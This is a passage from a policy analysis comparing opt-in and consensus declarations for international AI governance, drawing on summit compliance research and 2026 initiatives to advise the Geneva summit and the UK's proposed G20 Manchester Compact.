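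Their objection was mainly about procedure. In a February 2021 paper, India and South Africa argued that members had never agreed to start these negotiations and that adding the results without consensus would undermine the organisation's founding rules. They also feared that groups of willing members would set the agenda and neglect subjects that matter to poorer countries, such as agriculture. Supporters replied that a country that does not want an agreement should not be able to deny it to 120 others. Both arguments have force. The rules do require consensus, but a member that can veto an agreement that places no burden on it has strong bargaining power, and may be tempted to use it to gain something unrelated.

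### Do governments keep voluntary promises?

Researchers have studied compliance with summit promises for more than 30 years, mostly at the G7 and the G20. In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989*, George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels (1992) identified 209 economic promises in the communiqués of 15 annual summits that were precise enough to check. They scored each against what governments later did, and the average score was about 0.31, where 1 meant complete fulfilment. Promises on trade and energy did better than those on inflation and growth, perhaps because a government controls its tariffs more directly than its growth rate.

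The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has run the longest series since then. After each summit it picks a sample of commitments, usually around 20 out of a much larger number, and its analysts check whether each member has acted on them before the next summit. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and -1 for failure, and convert the average to a percentage. The G7's long-run average is roughly 75%, and the G20's is a little lower.

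These percentages can make compliance look better than it was. A government that only partly kept every promise would score zero, which converts to 50%. A result of 75% could mean that half the governments complied fully and half partly. The analysts also look for action consistent with the promise, which is easier to find when the promise is vague. A pledge to "strengthen cooperation" can score higher than a pledge to cut emissions by a third, even if the emissions pledge leads to far more change.

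Selection is a harder problem, because states tend to sign pledges to do what they already intend to do. Suppose ten governments consider a pledge to test advanced AI models before release, and five of them have already budgeted for a testing body. Those five sign and the other five do not. A year later, all of the signatories and none of the other governments are testing models, even though the pledge had no effect on what any of them did.

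The REAIM Blueprint's clause on human control of nuclear weapons committed the United States, the United Kingdom and France to nothing new. In August 2022, all three had already promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in decisions on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and the Blueprint repeats their wording almost exactly. A researcher who found them complying in 2025 would be measuring a policy older than the Blueprint. RSIS (2025) singled out the clause for its potential to develop norms, and it may still do so by bringing in other states.

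Political scientists have argued about how much of a commitment's apparent effect is due to selection. The best-known dispute concerns a binding commitment to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that these countries already differed from the others when they signed, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once the analysis allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed and still found an effect. Even with decades of data on a legal obligation, researchers struggled to agree on how much signing had changed countries' behavior.

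Governments negotiating consensus texts at the G7 and G20 fit the wording to what they already plan to do. With an opt-in declaration, governments whose plans don't match the text can also decline to sign, which makes a simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories especially misleading. A better test would record each government's policies and budgets before the text is circulated, then look for later changes that the government had not already planned.

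### What carries over to AI summits

A host that asks for something specific should expect important governments to decline. This happened with coal at COP26 and probably with military AI in A Coruña. The AI summits' record is similar, since China declined the Seoul ministers' pledge on severe-risk thresholds. Softening the wording can also lose signatories, because governments that want more may then refuse, as the UK and Germany did over P4G.

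A signature also commits the government that signs more than the country. The United States signed the military texts of 2023 and 2024 under one president and declined to sign the next under another, and its methane policy changed just as quickly. AI summits are at least as vulnerable to changes of government, because they have no permanent staff to continue the work after an election.

The methane pledge is of limited use as a precedent for AI. It has a baseline, a deadline and a quantity that scientists can estimate without relying on governments. AI has nothing comparable, since there is no agreed unit for the risk from an advanced model and the evidence is often held inside companies. AI summits could still name things that can be checked or counted, such as whether a government has a testing body and how many models it has examined before release.

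A long list of signatories is less valuable for an AI pledge than for a methane pledge. Every country emits methane, so each new participant can contribute to the target. Only a few countries are home to the developers of the most capable AI models, and signatures from a hundred other countries cannot replace theirs on a pledge about how to build those models. Wide membership matters more for pledges on sharing access to AI or on how to use it in public services.

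The military comparison is also limited, because a defence ministry can change its own procurement rules and train its own officers. A government that signs a civil AI declaration usually has to persuade or compel private companies, and compelling them may require a law that its parliament has not passed.

Signatories at AI summits would face the WTO problem only if they wanted a body that decides by consensus to adopt their text. The UN General Assembly, where the Netherlands and South Korea have already taken their work on military AI, is an easier route.

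## Weighing flexibility against fragmentation

Supporters of opt-in declarations value their flexibility, because willing governments can publish an ambitious text without waiting for reluctant ones. Critics worry about fragmentation, since different groups of governments end up with different texts and public attention goes to the governments that didn't sign.

Both sides gained new evidence in the autumn of 2026, when governments issued several non-binding texts on advanced AI outside the summit series. The most ambitious came on 21 September from the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent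 evaluation. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

### The case for opt-in texts

The basic argument for opt-in declarations is that no single government can stop the others from agreeing to one. For the September call, Stubb and Støre needed only the leaders who agreed with them. The call would have had little chance as a consensus text among the main AI powers, since the head of the American delegation in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI only seven months earlier.

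Critics reply that an important government can still have an effective veto if the host badly wants its signature, as India wanted the American one. But the host can always stop bargaining and publish the declaration without that signature. Finland and Norway were also not hosting a summit, so a missing signature mattered less to them than it would have to France or India.

Willing governments can use an opt-in text to go further than the rest. A government can set up a body to test AI models without one, but some measures work better when several governments take them together. A warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches every country where people use the model, and test results are easier to compare if the testers use the same methods. Two governments can often arrange such cooperation without a summit. In November 2026 Norway and Britain signed a non-binding statement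 under which Norway's national AI hub would seek closer cooperation with the UK's AI Security Institute on testing. They aim to follow it with a more specific memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

Speed is another advantage. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call an arrangement "soft" if it is weak in obligation, precision or delegation (giving a third party authority to interpret or apply the rules). They explain that soft arrangements take less time to negotiate and restrict governments less. Such arrangements also suit subjects that governments do not yet understand well, such as AI, because governments can learn from experience before they bind themselves.

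Drafters can also reach agreement quickly by leaving out the difficult parts. In the September call, leaders wanted states to meet when models cross thresholds but did not define them, so the work that the Seoul ministers planned in 2024 still needs doing. The leaders also made requests of companies, governments in general and UN members, but promised nothing specific themselves. A quick text may still put a subject on the agenda for slower negotiations. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said that the UN summit, held in Barbados two months later, had heeded the call. She had an interest in saying so, but the call plausibly did influence the summit.

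Finally, governments that stay out at first can join later. The September call "remains open for endorsement", and it may have gained a country within a day. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission the next day. The difference could also come from counting Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed.

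The governments that join late are often those that had no objection, as with New Zealand after Bletchley. A government that did object has little reason to change its mind, because it can benefit from other countries' testing without signing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom were more hopeful, arguing in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group that starts with its keenest members and admits others in stages can end up cooperating more deeply than one that includes everyone from the start. By the time the reluctant states arrive, the early members have set the terms. This works best for an organisation that outsiders want to join, such as the European Union, and a declaration offers them much less.

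### The case against

The most visible drawback is that a refusal can overshadow the agreement, as happened in Paris. The September call suggests that this depends partly on the setting. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were all missing, but Stanciuc described the leaders' demands first and mentioned the absentees much later in the article. Nobody had gathered these governments in one place and asked them to sign in front of reporters, so their absence did not look like a snub. A host could copy this by publishing a contested text some weeks before or after its summit, but it would lose some of the publicity that helps persuade governments to sign.

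A more lasting problem is that texts multiply. Governments issued at least four in nine weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Who took part | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Testing, shared incident reports, a possible international institution |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Governments, researchers and AI companies | Tests for dangerous capabilities, warnings about serious incidents |
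| 12 November | UK–Norway statement of intent | Two governments | Computing infrastructure, model testing, international oversight |
| 23 November | Bridgetown Call to Action | Participants in a special summit in Barbados | Investment in AI capacity in the Global South |

These texts overlap. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes the Paris pledge as one to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents, which is much of what Finland's president had called for in September. The Paris declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), begins by reaffirming a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe and useful AI. The UN says its annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is meant to bring "every country to the same table".

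Every extra forum needs officials to attend it, and a small foreign ministry may have only one or two people who follow AI. Large states can staff these forums more easily and take each issue to the one where they expect to do best. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit from fragmented international law for this reason. Weaker states gain strength by trading support across many issues in one forum, which is harder when each issue has its own group.

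Robert Keohane and David Victor took a more favourable view in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a set of loosely connected institutions and agreements with no overall authority. They thought it could adapt more easily than a single comprehensive treaty, which they considered unlikely for climate anyway. But they warned that a regime complex can become incoherent.

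Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied this debate to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body would have more political power and avoid duplication, but might be slow and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They thought a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate efforts began to organise themselves.

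The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The call from Finland and Norway seems to have influenced a later summit, which is some sign of organisation. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, left that summit still asking for a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His request suggests that the existing texts did not add up to such a framework.

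Hosts may also weaken a text to collect more names. Consensus texts have a similar weakness, but a consensus meeting has a fixed membership, so its host gains nothing by seeking more signatories, whereas an opt-in host can always aim for a higher total than the previous summit's, as India did. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), an analysis by the Washington research group DFRLab, criticized the New Delhi declaration for setting out principles "without the accountability mechanisms" needed to apply them. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speech about the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers, likewise called principles without implementation "decoration."

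The last objection is the hardest to answer. The states whose companies build the most capable models lose little by staying out of an opt-in text. They keep their trade and technology, and other states' promises do not stop their companies from carrying on. A treaty would not solve this, because these states could decline to ratify it or, under consensus, block the text altogether. The objection applies to voluntary cooperation in general, but it is especially serious for AI because so few states have such companies.

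One answer is to offer members something that outsiders cannot have, which economists call a club good. William Nordhaus modelled this for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would set a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. He found that without such a penalty, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little.

Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains, is more like a club than any of the AI summit declarations are. Norway, which GovConExec counts as the 15th signatory, hopes membership will improve its economic security, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Norway has joined this group while leading a call on safety that the United States has not signed. Variable geometry is meant to allow such combinations, but it also lets the United States have Norway's cooperation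 on supply chains without conceding anything on safety.

A safety club would need a comparable benefit, such as shared test results or early warning of dangerous capabilities. It would be odd to withhold a warning about a biological weapon from a country because it had not signed the declaration. Technical help is easier to reserve for members, but then the countries with the weakest institutions might go without it.

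### Breadth, depth and the states that matter

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had earlier argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often keep their promises because the promises require little change, so a good compliance record may not mean much. The more change an agreement requires, the more a state can gain by cheating, and so the more enforcement the agreement needs. Opt-in declarations have no enforcement, so the theory suggests that they will usually require little change, or that the governments that sign a demanding one will mostly be those that already agree with it.

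Michael Gilligan showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that an agreement has to trade breadth for depth only if every member must adopt the same policy, because each reluctant member then weakens the common policy. If members can accept different levels of commitment, a reluctant state can join at a low level without affecting the others. This is the best theoretical argument for issuing a general declaration together with a stronger statement that only some states sign.

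An invented example shows why the number of signatures is a poor guide to which text does more. Suppose companies release 100 frontier models a year, and outside experts already test 30 of them before release. A host has two possible texts:

- Ninety states, including every state with a frontier developer, would sign a weak text encouraging such tests. It would lead to tests of five more models in every 100.
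- Only 28 of those states would sign a strong text, under which governments arrange the tests themselves. It would lead to tests of 50 more in every 100 models developed in those states.

In the first case, the states that don't sign the strong text host most frontier development, and the 28 that do sign are home to only four of the models. In the second case, the 28 are home to 80. The table shows how many additional models experts would test.

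| | The 28 host 4 of the 100 models | The 28 host 80 of the 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak text, 90 signatories | 5 | 5 |
| Strong text, 28 signatories | 2 | 40 |
| Both texts | About 7 | 41 |

The strong text does better when its signatories' share of the models is above 10%, which is the weak text's effect divided by the strong text's (5/50). The totals of 90 and 28 don't affect this threshold, and adding states with no frontier developers to either text would change nothing in the table.

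The result depends a lot on how much effect the weak text has. If it led to one extra test instead of five, the strong text would lead to twice as many extra tests as the weak one, even in the first case. Five may be too high, because there is little evidence that general declarations change what developers do.

Governments can also set conditions for companies outside their territory. Suppose the 28 applied the strong text to every model sold in their markets, and companies sold half of the other 96 models there. The text would then cover 52 models in the first case and produce 26 extra tests. Applying the text this way would require law or at least procurement rules, which go much further than a declaration. The strong text could also lose coverage if developers moved to avoid the tests. If they moved the development of 20 of the 80 models in the second case, the text would produce 30 extra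 tests instead of 40.

Issuing both texts gives the best result in each column, but only if none of the 28 governments skips the strong text because a weak one is available. A host can reduce that risk by asking governments to sign the strong text first.

The September call resembles the first case because neither the United States nor China joined. But Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia did, and companies want to sell to them. If these governments made testing a condition of sale, the requirement would affect far more models than their countries' developers build.

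### What a signature tells other people

Companies and other governments read declarations partly to predict what will happen next. A signature helps them do this only if governments with different intentions would respond differently when asked to sign.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a government will require tests of frontier models within three years. If every government signs a vague declaration regardless of what it intends, a signature should leave the company's estimate at 50%. Suppose instead that the text is specific, and that governments sign it 80% of the time if they intend to require tests and 20% of the time if they don't. A signature should then raise the estimate to 80%, and a refusal should lower it to 20%.

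Refusals are often less informative than this because governments also decline for other reasons. If only 50% of the governments that plan to require tests sign, because the rest dislike the title or want to avoid annoying an ally, a refusal would lower the estimate only to about 38%. An official explanation can recover some of the lost information, which is one reason for a host to invite refusing governments to publish one.

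Signing a general declaration is also weak evidence that a government will act on it. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for governments to make a signal believable. They can spend something in advance that they would spend only if they meant it, or put themselves in a position where backing down would hurt them later. Signing a general declaration does neither. Funding a testing body would be an example of the first, and a prime minister's promise with a date attached might be an example of the second, at least in a country where voters cared about it.

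Investors probably pay little attention to declarations, which is reasonable because a signature on a non-binding text changes no company's costs until a government acts on it. An investor in New Delhi would have learned more about American policy from Michael Kratsios's speech rejecting global governance than from the American signature on the declaration. A specific text would have been more useful, even if the United States had refused to sign it, because a refusal would have been consistent with the speech.

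Open disagreement is therefore better than a vague text when people need to plan around what particular governments will do. For example, a government deciding whether to build its own testing body needs to know whether it can rely on test results from Washington or Beijing. If every country signed a vague text, that government might be falsely reassured.

The longer list of signatories is sometimes more informative. At Bletchley, few people knew whether China and the United States would sign any common text on AI risk, so it was news that both did. After New Delhi, another general declaration signed by all the main AI powers would be less surprising, and people would learn very little from it.

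Absence from one text can also mislead, because a country that is missing from it may still be interested in AI cooperation. South Africa and Türkiye are not on the New Delhi list, but the South African president and the Turkish foreign minister both later joined the September call.

### What form should Geneva choose?

Switzerland has not said whether the Geneva summit will produce a declaration. On 12 August 2026 the government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and said it wanted to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" with a lasting effect. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) does not mention a declaration, but it states that sponsors will not influence the "political outcomes", so the government seems to expect some. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications refers to "potential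 initiatives and outcomes" and says the framework should stay open enough to allow for developments in the field.

Gianotti's background suits an emphasis on practical projects. CERN runs expensive facilities shared by many member states, work that is closer to joint testing than to drafting communiqués. But CERN also has a treaty and a budget, while Switzerland estimates that the summit's main event will cost only about 6 million Swiss francs. Any project that Geneva launches will need money and staff from elsewhere.

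Outside groups also want something practical. The *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) from ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and peace, drew on a consultation and recommended that Switzerland build "a practical implementation layer" for international cooperation. Participants wanted working groups before the summit and a clear account of how their contributions would affect the outcome. Switzerland has since announced a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva, open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. DFRLab wanted the summit to move from setting out a vision to clarifying shared principles and choosing areas for coordinated action.

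A new general declaration would do little of this. Ninety states agreed to one in New Delhi, and the UN dialogue is a better place for principles that every country should discuss. Switzerland could issue a chair's summary and invite governments to sign two or three short texts on specific projects. A text on reporting serious AI incidents, for example, could name an office in each country to receive reports and set a date for a trial exchange. Only some governments would sign, but anyone could check whether their offices existed.

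The drawback is that leaders like to have something to announce, and a summary written by the host gives them no share of the credit. Some may be less willing to attend a summit without a declaration. If Switzerland decides it needs one, it could limit the declaration to a page, refer to existing texts instead of restating them, and circulate the draft early enough for governments to object before the summit.

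### What form should the Manchester Compact take?

Britain faces a different choice because it will be working through the G20, which customarily decides by consensus. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that in September he presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the aim is to sign the compact at the leaders' summit in November 2027.

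*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People must be able to see when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

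G20 members would probably accept the last of these easily, and they might also accept a general statement about human control. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because someone has to decide who the experts are and what they may inspect. American and Chinese officials may both dislike the idea of foreigners examining their leading companies' models.

A consensus text backed by the United States and China would cover most frontier development, which no opt-in text without them can do, but it might be very weak. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the US far behind China, so there may be some room for agreement, but probably not on detailed obligations.

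The G20's custom of consensus leaves room for dissent. In Hamburg in 2017, leaders took note in their joint declaration of the American decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and the other members recorded that they considered the agreement irreversible. In Johannesburg in 2025, leaders adopted a declaration even though the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to the declaration. Britain could use the Hamburg approach to record a disagreement on one guardrail without losing the rest. The Johannesburg approach would be a poor model for an AI compact, because the United States, which was absent, has the most important developers.

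A mixed form looks more promising. All G20 members could agree on a short consensus text on human control, and willing governments, including some outside the G20, could sign an opt-in annex on incident reports and independent checks. The United States and China might accept the text and ignore the annex, and the text alone would change little. But if Britain insisted on consensus for everything, those two countries could weaken the checks for everyone or block the compact altogether.

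Timing also favours an annex. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Governments that like the standards could start using them in 2027 and report their experience at the leaders' summit. The Geneva summit, five months before that, would be a convenient place to compare results and collect more signatures.

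Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the government keeps to that order and waits for consensus, a G20 member that blocks the compact could also delay British law. An agreement among willing governments would let ministers go ahead without waiting for the last objector.

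Britain could also sign the September call, which covers much of the same ground. It had not signed when the call came out. Burnham may have thought joining would make Britain look less neutral to Washington and Beijing. But senior figures from several G20 members have already endorsed mandatory testing in that text, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, and Türkiye's foreign minister. It would be wasteful for the British negotiations to ignore those endorsements.

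### Questions for choosing a form

A host deciding between one text, several texts and a chair's summary could ask:

- **Which governments must take part for the promise to work?** If only a few can carry it out, the host should settle the wording with them before seeking a long list. If it depends on wide use, as with access to AI, one broad text makes more sense.
- **Do the objections concern one part of the draft or its whole purpose?** A separate text can deal with a disputed section. It won't win over a government that dislikes the entire project.
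- **What would signatories do that they have not already planned?** If nobody can name anything, a chair's summary would record the discussion with much less work.
- **Who will do the work after the summit?** A stronger text needs an office, a budget or at least a named official, or it may lapse as the Seoul thresholds pledge did.
- **Has another group already published something similar?** Joining or extending that text is usually better than writing a new one.
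- **Would people learn something useful from a refusal?** If so, the host should keep the specific wording and publish the names. If it needs to keep rivals talking while they are still far apart, it may do better to issue a summary and ask for signatures later.
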